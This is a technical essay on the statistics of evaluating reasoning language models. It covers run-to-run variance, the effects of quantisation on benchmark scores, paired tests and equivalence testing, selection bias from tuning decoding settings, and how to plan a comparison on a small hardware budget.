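In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated every test 30 times. They compared twelve models, and also ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model in several steps or searching over partial solutions) that all used the same small model. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the best strategy outscored the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored the second-best in 88%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 77% win rate means the two averages are about one standard deviation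 apart. Comparing averages of ten runs would then identify the better strategy about 99% of the time.

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, and in several cases they were more spread out than at 0.7. This fits what the rounding studies found about greedy decoding on shared hardware.

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variation in individual answers by cause. About three quarters came from differences between tasks, systems and questions, and about 1% came from some runs being better overall than others. The remaining quarter or so had no identifiable cause. Most of it is probably chance on single questions, since a model that solves a question in 18 of 30 runs produces this kind of variation. The small share for whole runs supports the assumption behind the formula above, that the answers in a run don't all get better or worse together.

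Repeating a benchmark can't reveal a fault that affects every run. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 came last of the twelve models with an average score of 0.23 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.24), below the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano when that model was prompted to reason step by step. R1's low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the answer format or the output limit than from its ability, and another 30 runs would only have narrowed the confidence interval.

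### Training gains that didn't survive more runs

In early 2025 several groups trained the distilled Qwen 1.5B model further with reinforcement learning and reported better scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models under the same set-up, using ten seeds for the contest benchmarks and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
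| OpenRS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| OpenRS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| OpenRS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and AMC. In the new test, the three OpenRS models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME 2024, well within the chance variation between runs. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, each more than three times the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimated gain). Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

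The verdict that FastCuRL's gains didn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025 is a little harsh, since it gained 4.7 points there with a standard error of about 2. It also did better than DeepScaleR on AMC. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant in isolation but is weaker evidence as one of many comparisons. Its gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points.

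A chart at the start of the paper makes the results look even worse by comparing the models' ten-run averages with the spread of single runs of the distilled model. All of the gains, including DeepScaleR's, fall inside that spread. But averages of ten runs vary only about a third as much as single runs, so a gain can lie well inside the single-run spread and still be real.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models that hadn't already learned from R1's solutions. Oat-Zero raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5%. LIMR, which started from the 7B version of the same model, raised the AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but the AIME 2025 score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. Extra runs on AIME 2024 would not have shown that the gain was missing on the 2025 exam. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions raised scores on both exams. OpenThinker-7B went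 from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 questions and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 ones.

### Reading a quantisation table

Liu and colleagues report that the distilled Qwen 7B scored 45.00% on AIME-120 in BF16 (54 of 120 questions), 43.33% after 4-bit AWQ (52) and 50.00% after 4-bit GPTQ (60). Taken at face value, the six-question gain would mean that rounding the weights with GPTQ made the model better at solving competition problems.

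The paper's April 2025 version does not give the number of runs, but its AIME-120 scores appear to come from single runs. The August 2025 revision for the COLM conference may include more runs, so what follows applies to the April figures.

The seed results show how much scores vary by chance. This model's standard deviation between runs was about 6 points on each 30-question AIME, which implies about 3 points on 120 questions. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so two runs of the same BF16 model would differ by 5 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. The table also contains dozens of AIME-120 scores, and a reader looking for surprises will notice the ones that chance raised the most.

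The same copy's other scores don't suggest an improvement either. It lost 2.0 points on MATH-500, 0.8 on GSM8K and 0.5 on GPQA-Diamond, and gained 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. Its average across all five benchmarks rose by 0.6 points, but without AIME it would have fallen by 0.5.

Liu and colleagues call a quantised model lossless if its average drops by at most 1 point, and risky if it drops by 3 or more. With one run per version, random variation between runs probably gives the difference between two averages a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, nearly all of it from AIME-120, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A quantised model can therefore easily be misclassified at the 1-point threshold. The 10-point losses at 3 bits are far too large for this variation to matter.

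### Comparing question by question

A quantised copy and its reference model answer the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them question by question. This cancels much of the variation due to which questions are in the benchmark, because a hard set lowers both models' scores. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions.

Only questions whose result flips between right and wrong after quantisation help show which version is better. If $b$ of the $N$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the score changes by $(c-b)/N$. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the one between $b$ and $c$ would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way.

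Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, ran Qwen3-0.6B on 150 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, once with simulated 8-bit weights and once with 4-bit weights. The model scored 64.0% with 8-bit weights and 55.3% with 4-bit weights. Only the 8-bit version answered 26 of the questions correctly, and only the 4-bit version answered another 13 correctly. If each of these 39 questions had been equally likely to favour either version, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.3% of the time, so even a drop of 8.7 points narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

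The published scores don't show which questions flipped to give the GPTQ copy its six extra correct answers on AIME. If the copy gained six and lost none, the p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven) is 0.03. If it gained nine and lost three, the p-value is 0.15. There were probably many more flips than that, because two runs of the same model disagree on a question with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering it correctly. The seed results put the average disagreement for this model at about 22%, or 27 of the 120 questions. With a similar number of flips, 16 gained and 10 lost, the p-value is 0.33.

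Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show that a loss is unlikely to be chance. In the greedy decoding tests described earlier, 3-bit AWQ reduced the small Qwen3 model from 23 correct AIME answers to 6. The p-value can't exceed about 0.002, however many answers flipped between right and wrong. After 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation, the model solved 15, and the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.13, depending on the flips. That loss is probably real, but the totals don't prove it.

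### Why flips cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for these changes. They tested six quantisation schemes on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit models, but many answers flipped under every scheme except 8-bit GPTQ, up to 13.6%. On GSM8K, where the models had to write out a solution, 12–30% flipped.

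Losses and gains nearly balance even though a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose, and only one option on a four-option question is correct. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change much more easily, because the model's two best options are usually closer in probability. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct answers on the knowledge test MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

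Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and 30 of those answers then become wrong. Of its 400 wrong answers, 53 also change, and if a little over a third of these become right, it gains about 20. About 50 answers have then switched between right and wrong, while the score has dropped by about 1 percentage point.

Dutta and colleagues argue that a quantised model should behave like the original, so evaluators should report flips (answers that change between right and wrong) as well as accuracy. Quantised models with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, even when their accuracy had stayed about the same. Most of their tests read the answer directly from the model's probabilities, so answers change only if the model changes. With a sampled chain of thought, some answers would flip even without quantisation, so evaluators also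 need to measure how often the original model's answers flip between runs.

With enough questions, even a small imbalance between correct answers lost and gained becomes detectable. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested 4-bit copies of models that answer questions about images. On a 9,000-question test of whether an object is in a picture, one copy lost 257 correct answers and gained 145. The evidence for this 1.24-point drop is far stronger than for the 8.7-point drop on 150 GSM8K problems. On a separate test of general ability, the same copy scored 0.4 points higher than the original.

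### How many questions it takes to detect a small loss

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can work out how large it has to be. Miller's formula for this needs the smallest loss worth detecting, $\delta$, and the variance of the difference on a single question. With one answer per version, the difference is −1 or +1 on a flip and 0 otherwise. If a share $f$ of the questions flip, the variance is $f - \delta^2$. The required number of questions is

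$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(f - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that is. For a flip rate of 10% and a loss of 1 point, this is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0999}{0.0001} \approx 7{,}840.$$

| Questions that flip | 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
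| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

The five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used have fewer than 2,500 questions in total. If quantisation changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions (a 10% flip rate), MATH-500 can reliably detect a loss of about 4 points and AIME-120 a loss of about 8. On a single AIME, a 10% flip rate is three questions, and even if the quantised model got all three wrong after the original got them right, the p-value would be 0.25.

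Running a benchmark several times can partly make up for having few questions. In Miller's general formula, collecting several answers per question reduces the variance from random differences between runs, but not the variance from real differences in what the two models can solve, which is large for unrelated models. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions (the size of GPQA-Diamond), collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

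A lightly quantised copy probably has nearly the same chance of success as its reference on most questions, so most of its flips come from random variation between runs, and repetition helps more. If all the flips came from this variation, ten runs of 784 questions would be as good as one run of 7,840. A 30-question AIME would need about 260 runs of each version to reach the same total, and the result would still apply only to those 30 questions. McNemar's test doesn't work with averages over several runs, so the evaluator would instead take the difference between the two versions' averages on each question and calculate the standard error from those differences.

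### "No significant loss" and "at most 1 point lost"

A test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. Khan and colleagues also tested a mixed version of their model, which used 4 bits for most tokens and 8 bits where the model was uncertain. It scored 1.3 points below the full 8-bit version. The difference was not significant (p = 0.84), but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 5.3, so the result does not rule out a sizeable loss.

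In *Offline AI Modules*, Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026) used McNemar's test to compare GGUF copies of three small models with their 16-bit originals on 400 news-classification items. They state that a non-significant result doesn't establish that two versions are equivalent. Rehman and Shafique likewise describe their 2-point tolerance as a reporting convention, not an equivalence test.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is unacceptably large until the data rule that out. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable, say 1 point. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of more than 1 point and one to rule out a gain of more than 1 point. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the paired difference and checks that all of it lies between −1 and +1. Someone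 who cares only about losses can drop the upper limit, which makes it a non-inferiority test.

Showing that two scores differ by less than one point takes at least as much data as looking for a loss. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, the 90% interval for the difference extends about $1.645\sqrt{0.1/n}$ to either side, where $n$ is the number of questions. Even if the two scores were equal, the interval would fit inside ±1 point only with more than 2,700 questions. For an 80% chance of passing this test when there is truly no difference, the evaluator needs about 8,600 questions, or about 6,200 to rule out only a loss of one point or more.

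A loss can be statistically significant and still acceptably small. For the image model that lost 257 answers and gained 145, the 90% interval for the loss is 0.9 to 1.6 points. That interval excludes zero, yet the copy would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, though not one with a 1-point margin.

No single row of the seven-model table can show that 4-bit weights are lossless to within 1 point, but the rows together give some evidence about it. If we average the scores of each model's AWQ and GPTQ copies, instead of taking the better one, all seven models lose accuracy, by between 0.3 and 2.9 points. If 4-bit quantisation made no difference, all seven scores would move in the same direction only once in 64 times. The average loss is 1.6 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 2.3. These calculations treat the seven models as independent, which overstates the strength of the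 evidence because six of them learned from the same teacher model. The results still suggest that 4-bit weights slightly reduce these models' accuracy, probably by more than the 1 point that Liu and colleagues count as lossless.

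## What a few settings can show about a model

The estimated loss of 1.6 points from 4-bit weights applies to the one setting Liu and colleagues used, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. A hundred more runs at that setting would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how large the loss is at any other setting.

### Three meanings of "A beats B"

Someone who says that model A beats model B may mean that A scores higher at one stated setting, that A scores higher when each model has its best setting, or that A scores higher on average over a range of settings. The scores in this table are invented to show how the three can disagree:

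| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 62 | 58 |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | 49 | 57 |
| Best of the two | 62 | 58 |
| Average of the two | 55.5 | 57.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two settings. Model A has the higher best score, but model B has the higher average. If the average is weighted by how much people use each setting, A scores higher when more than two thirds of use is at temperature 0.6.

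To compare two models at one setting, an evaluator only needs enough questions and runs at that setting. To compare them at their best settings, she has to try the same number of settings on each model, choose each model's best setting using one set of questions, and score the models at those settings on another set. Even then, either model might do better at a setting she didn't try.

The claim about an average needs a stated range, a decision about how much each part of it counts, and scores from many places within it. Suppose the gap between A and B varies across settings with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the gap between single runs at a fixed setting has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the evaluator draws $S$ settings at random from the range and runs each model $K$ times at each, the variance of the average gap is

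$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{SK}.$$

With $\tau$ at 4 points and $\sigma$ at 8, here is what 100 runs of each model can achieve:

| Settings | Runs per setting | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |

An evaluator who does all 100 runs on one setting will calculate a standard error of 0.8 points, because her runs don't capture the variation between settings. That figure is correct for the setting she tested but about five times too small for the whole range of settings.

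### How tuning inflates a score

When an evaluator tries ten settings and reports the highest score, luck helps to decide which one wins. If all ten are equally good and their random errors are independent, the winning score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The more settings she tries, the larger the excess:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
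| Average excess, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The distilled Qwen 7B's ten-run average on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best of ten equally good settings would look about 3 points better than it is. With one run per setting, it would look nearly 10 points better. The overestimate is smaller if one setting really is much better than the rest, since it would score highest without any luck.

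If two models get the same amount of tuning, their scores are inflated by about the same amount, and most of the inflation cancels when they are compared. If one model is tuned over 20 settings and the other over 2, the first gains a lead of 1.3 standard errors from the extra tries alone. Rerunning the best setting with new seeds removes the part of the inflation that came from lucky runs. The setting may also happen to suit the benchmark's particular questions, which can only be checked with new questions.

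### The dispute over min-p

Min-p, the filter that removes tokens far less probable than the leading one, has been at the centre of an argument about tuning. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reported that it produces better and more varied text than top-p and other filters, especially at high temperatures. Their GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B, an older model that isn't a reasoning model, give a different answer to each of the three claims:

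| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. The two filters are therefore about level at 0.7, min-p is probably ahead at 1.0, and it is far ahead at 1.5. Over the five temperatures it averages 18.1%, against 12.9% for top-p. But greedy decoding gets 39.4% from the same model, and at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2 the filters reach their best scores with the usual thresholds, 40.0% for top-p and 40.3% for min-p. On best settings, that is a tie. (Much higher min-p thresholds reached 44.1%, in a separate table with no matching search for top-p alone.)

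Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested the claim about best settings on a much larger scale. They ran 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six thresholds each for top-k, top-p and min-p and three seeds per setting. For each filter, they drew $N$ settings at random and kept the highest score, then repeated this 150 times and averaged the results, for $N$ from 1 to 100. The average estimates the best score to expect from a filter after trying $N$ settings. Reporting results against a tuning budget goes back to Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*. The scores still contain selection bias, but the amount is similar for each filter.

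Min-p had no consistent advantage. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) counts 15 models on which the choice of filter made little difference and three on which top-p did better. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format was meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and his co-authors repeated the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now led on two Gemma models. The sweeps took about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards.

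Schaeffer and colleagues also found unequal tuning in a creative-writing test, in which a language model judged stories against others written with plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. The original table listed the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1%). The revised paper lists the higher rate for top-p, 50.4%.

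The revised paper also contains a clear example of selection bias. Of nearly 40 configurations in the writing test, min-p at temperature 1.5 with a threshold of 0.1 had the highest win rate, 56.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues use in their main results. In their appendix, a second run of the same configuration with a different seed scored 52.9%.

Min-p's developers argue that users normally pick a temperature and keep it, so comparing filters at fixed temperatures matches real use. They say they took their thresholds from common recommendations and earlier research. They also compared 20 configurations of each filter on accuracy and variety together, and min-p gave the better trade-off. After the criticism, they added the human ratings of plain sampling that they had left out. They also ran a second human study, which they interpret as support for min-p and their critics interpret as evidence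 against it.

The critics have the better case on accuracy. Results at fixed temperatures can fairly support a claim about those temperatures, but min-p's large leads come at 1.5 and above, where the model scores less than half of what it scores with greedy decoding. Someone who wants varied stories may have a reason to use such high temperatures, but a mathematics benchmark can't settle whether min-p helps them.

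Later evidence suggests the result depends on the model as well as the temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen instruction-tuned models on 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, mainly because they ran to the token limit or never stated an answer. The other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa compared filters on six of these seven, and no filter improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, though with so few questions a gain of up to 9 points remains possible. At 1.3, filters helped every fragile model La Rosa tried them on, and at 1.0, min-p raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 11 points.

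Measuring small differences between filters takes a lot of computation. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reduces it by letting two filters share their random draws. Most filters keep the most probable tokens down to some cut-off, so for any two of them, one filter's set contains the other's. In the three-token example from the start, at temperature 1, top-p 0.9 keeps two tokens and min-p 0.05 keeps all three. The software draws a token from the larger set. In this example, the token is also in the smaller set 92.2% of the time, and both filters then use it. Otherwise, top-p draws again from its own set and the two texts diverge. Each filter still picks tokens with its usual probabilities, but if the texts never diverge on a question, that question adds no noise to the comparison.

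This method reduced the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with pairing by question alone. Even so, detecting a one-point difference would take an estimated 8 to 32 answers per question on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and about 210 on AIME 2025. The AIME estimate is so uncertain that even an unlimited number of answers to its 30 questions might not be enough. The method can't be used to compare a quantised copy with its reference, because both filters have to start from the same probabilities.

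### When the loss from quantisation depends on decoding

Suppose a 4-bit copy scores 2 points below its reference at temperature 0.6 and 6 points below at 1.0. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one choice depends on the other. If $R$ is the reference model's score and $Q$ the quantised copy's, its size is

$$(R_{1.0} - Q_{1.0}) - (R_{0.6} - Q_{0.6}),$$

or 4 points in this example. All four scores bring their own random error, so the evaluator needs four times as many runs in total to measure an interaction as precisely as a simple loss. To detect an interaction half the size of the loss, she needs 16 times as many.

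Some of the earlier results make it likely that quantisation and evaluation settings interact. Greedy decoding made loops more common in a 2-bit model, a low output limit hid part of a 2-bit model's accuracy loss, and a penalty on hesitation words recovered much of the accuracy one 3-bit copy had lost.

La Rosa tested precision and decoding settings in combination on seven of the thirteen models. Each ran as a Q8_0, Q6_K, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_M file, with greedy decoding, plain sampling and six filter configurations, and at three temperatures wherever sampling was on. Quantisation didn't change how much the models' scores fell at higher temperatures, and La Rosa cites Prasad and Pal (2026) for the same finding. This is reassuring for ordinary chat models, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because La Rosa ran the Qwen3 models with thinking turned off and limited answers to 512 tokens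 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. Rounding errors have little room to build up in such short answers. With 50 questions per task, the test could also easily miss an interaction of a few points.

None of the studies of long-reasoning models cited so far tests each of several precisions at several temperatures and top-p values. So it is unknown whether 4-bit quantisation lowers a reasoning model's scores more at temperature 1.0 than at 0.6.

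### Two attempts to shorten the reasoning

Lian and colleagues tried to reduce token inflation in copies of Qwen3-4B quantised with GPTQ by changing the decoding or the prompt. For decoding, they used a repetition penalty, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared in the prompt or the output. It divides positive logits by a number $r$ and multiplies negative ones by $r$.

With $r = 1.1$, the penalty lowers a used token's logit from 20 to 18.2, below an unused token's logit of 19. In a long solution, most digits, brackets and variable names have appeared before, so the penalty discourages them along with the needless "wait". The penalty is also mathematically odd, because adding 5 to every logit changes its effect but leaves the model's unpenalised probabilities the same. On AIME 2025, penalties from 1.1 to 1.4 shortened the reasoning but often clearly reduced accuracy.

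The researchers also added one of three instructions to the prompt and ran 100 MBPP programming problems:

| Instruction | 4-bit accuracy | 4-bit tokens | 3-bit accuracy | 3-bit tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5,380 | 88% | 9,704 |
| Do not think | 90% | 4,496 | 83% | 7,494 |
| Use few tokens | 87% | 5,211 | 77% | 6,710 |
| Do not restate | 81% | 3,767 | 80% | 7,367 |

Telling the 4-bit copy not to think shortened its reasoning by 16% with no loss of accuracy, but with the same instruction the 3-bit copy solved five fewer problems. The most harmful instruction also differed between the copies. This looks like an interaction between prompt and precision, but each score comes from one greedy answer per problem, and gaps of three to five problems could be chance. The comparison also has no BF16 row, so it can't rule out that the instructions shorten any version's reasoning rather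 than reverse an effect of quantisation.

### The best use of a fixed amount of memory

People with limited hardware often have to choose a model's size as well as its precision, because the same card may hold a large model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 8 bits with more room for its chain of thought. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026) compared over 1,700 combinations of model size, weight precision, reasoning length, number of answers and cache compression. They mostly used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and normally averaged over 32 answers per question at temperature 0.6. To control the reasoning length, they inserted "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early and made it give a final answer when it reached the length limit.

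On AIME 2025, the best use of extra memory depended on whether the weights took up more than about 4.2 GB, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below that size, larger or more precise weights improved accuracy more than longer reasoning did. For example, the 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6B model with 18,000, though both were at 8 bits and needed about 2.6 GB for weights and cache. Above that size, longer reasoning helped more, until accuracy levelled out. Majority voting over several answers was also a good use of memory only for the larger models.

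The best precision depended on the task. On AIME 2025, the 8B model at 8 bits (8.9 GB of weights) consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits (9.3 GB), and 8 or 16 bits also worked better for programming problems. On GPQA-Diamond, 4-bit weights were generally the best use of memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge depends on the number of parameters, while calculation depends on their precision. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

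The longest answers from a 4-bit 32B model don't fit on a 24 GB card. The 14B model at 8 bits does fit, taking 20.1 GB with a cache for 30,000 tokens, and it also made better use of memory on AIME. This is compatible with the small losses that other studies found at 4 bits, because a 32B model may lose only a point or two to quantisation and still be a poor choice if a smaller model does as well in less space.

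### One common setting or each model's own

An evaluator comparing two models can run both at one common setting or each at the setting its developer recommends. With a common setting, no decoding difference can explain the result. A common setting also protects against hidden tuning, since a developer may have picked the recommended temperature after many tries, possibly on the same benchmark.

The same temperature can affect two models very differently. In La Rosa's tests, raising it from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro score by 38 points, while seven other models lost at most 10. If one of those seven had trailed Llama by 20 points at 0.7, it would have led by at least 8 at 1.3, so the ranking would have depended on which common temperature the evaluator chose. Developers' own temperature values also differ widely. La Rosa lists 0.15 for Mistral's instruction-tuned models, 0.6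 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a default of 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

Matching the settings by their effect doesn't fully solve the problem. Khanbayov and Kurban adjusted pairs of filters to keep the same average share of the probability, but the filters still usually produced different texts because the shares differed from one token to the next.

Scores at each developer's recommended settings show what people get when they follow the developer's instructions. They can't show which model would score higher at its best setting, because one developer may have searched for a good setting and another may have guessed. For most readers choosing between two models, these scores are still more useful than scores at a common setting, though adding a comparison at a common setting shows whether the ranking depends on the recommendations. None of the studies cited here tests the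 same models both ways, so it is unclear how often the choice changes a ranking.

For a quantised copy and its reference, the two approaches usually give the same settings, because most people run the copy with the settings the developer recommends for the original. If an evaluator wants to know whether the copy does better at another temperature, she has to search just as widely for the reference. Otherwise the comparison will favour the copy because its temperature was tuned more.

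## How to plan an evaluation on a small budget

Suppose a researcher has one 24 GB card and wants to compare two open reasoning models on contest mathematics. Model A has 32 billion parameters and fits on her card only as a 4-bit copy. Model B has 8 billion and fits in its original 16-bit format. She can use her own card to test which of the two files works better on it. To learn which of the two released models is better, she also has to run model A at 16 bits on a rented machine.

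### What fits on the card

Kim and colleagues list the memory that each Qwen3 model needs. For one answer of 30,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache, the totals in gigabytes are:

| Model | Weights | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B at 16 bits | 15.3 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| 14B at 4 bits | 9.3 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 14B at 8 bits | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.1 |
| 32B at 4 bits | 18.0 | 7.3 | 25.3 |

An 8-bit cache reduces the 32B model's memory use to 21.7 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) used an 8-bit cache for all sixteen configurations they ran on a card of that size.

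It's hard to say in advance whether the larger quantised model or the smaller unquantised one will do better. On AIME 2025, the 4-bit 32B model in Kim and colleagues' tests took more memory than the 16-bit 8B model without making better use of it. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave models fifteen data-engineering tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable, and let them run code and correct their own files. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 60 of 75 attempts at 4 bits and 61 at 16 bits, and the 4-bit version beat the unquantised 4-billion-parameter model. The evidence favours precision for contest mathematics and size for some other work, so our researcher has good reason to test both models.

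She also has to choose the software. Marie found that llama.cpp is very slow when it handles many questions at once, and that vLLM's support for GGUF files is experimental and slow. Converting a GGUF file back to 16 bits for vLLM is error-prone, and the arithmetic then differs slightly from what users of the file get. If she doesn't need GGUF, an AWQ or GPTQ copy in vLLM is easier because she can run the reference in the same program.

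### Which questions, and how many answers to each

A single AIME has too few questions for this comparison, and MATH-500 is too easy for most recent models. She wants problems that both models sometimes get wrong. OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, is a reasonable source. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the distilled Qwen 7B scored 67.3% on it, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 2 points for every model. Suppose she draws 500 problems at random from OlympiadBench and recent AIMEs.

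*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving time in tests of quantised copies by leaving out questions whose result never changes across repeated runs of the original model. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was run ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, 5,604 questions came out the same every time. The remaining questions, about half, included 86% of those that flipped in a 4-bit copy. Because the method requires ten extra runs, it saves time overall only for someone who tests many copies of one model. It doesn't suit a comparison of two different models, because a filter based on model A's runs would remove problems that A always solves and model B never does, which are exactly the kind the comparison needs.

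Now the budget. Assume that answers average 12,000 tokens and that her card writes 200 tokens a second in total. Then 500 answers take 6 million tokens and a little over eight hours, or one night. She sets aside one night for checks and four for the comparison, which gives her 1,000 answers from each model. If the two models disagree on 21% of the questions, and a third of that variance comes from lasting differences in what they can solve, the possible splits compare like this:

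| Questions | Answers to each, per model | Standard error of the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 33 | 5.0 |

Adding new questions is more useful than collecting repeated answers to the same ones, as long as good new questions are available. For example, an evaluator with four nights to compare two models on 500 problems can spend two nights collecting one answer to each problem from each model at the developers' recommended settings. She can then use the other two nights to run both models at one common setting and see whether the ranking holds.

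### A night of checks

An evaluator with a small budget can start with a quick check of the quantised model on MATH-500. If its score is more than 3% below the original model's, the evaluator can rerun the test several times to confirm the drop before rejecting the quantised model.

This is worth a few hours because some quantised files fail, and you can't tell which from the label. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, from Marie's newsletter The Kaitchup, compares two large models quantised in broadly the same way. Qwen3.5 397B made only about 18% more errors than the original when most of its weights could take just three values, but Minimax M2.5 scored far below its original even in some 4-bit versions. The software can also be at fault. Kübler and colleagues saw the score of a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3 70B fall from 57.2% to 17.7%. They traced the drop to a probable bug in vLLM, because the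 same file did much better in another program.

Our researcher then runs 50 of her problems on each model and reads some of the answers, looking for template faults, correct answers that the checker rejects, and answers cut off at the output limit. She also uses this pilot to check her guess of 12,000 tokens. If the real average is 18,000, each night covers only about 330 problems.

### The main run and when to stop

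Suppose the 4-bit copy of model A solves 400 of the 500 problems (80.0%) and model B solves 375 (75.0%). Model A solves 65 problems that model B misses, and model B solves 40 that model A misses. The lead is 5.0 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 9.0, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02. Model A's file is probably the better choice for her card at these settings, though she may still prefer model B if it is much faster.

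Evaluators should fix the number of problems before they start. If they test for significance after every 100 problems, up to 500, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, their chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models rises from 5% to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below 0.01 at each of the five tests keeps that chance below 5%. Adding another 100 problems because the p-value came out at 0.06 also raises the chance of a false positive.

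An evaluator can safely stop early if a fault has spoiled every answer, or if the confidence interval is narrow enough for her decision and she chose that width in advance. If a 3-point lead wouldn't change which model she uses, she doesn't need to run the evaluation for two more nights to measure one.

### Anchoring the quantised score

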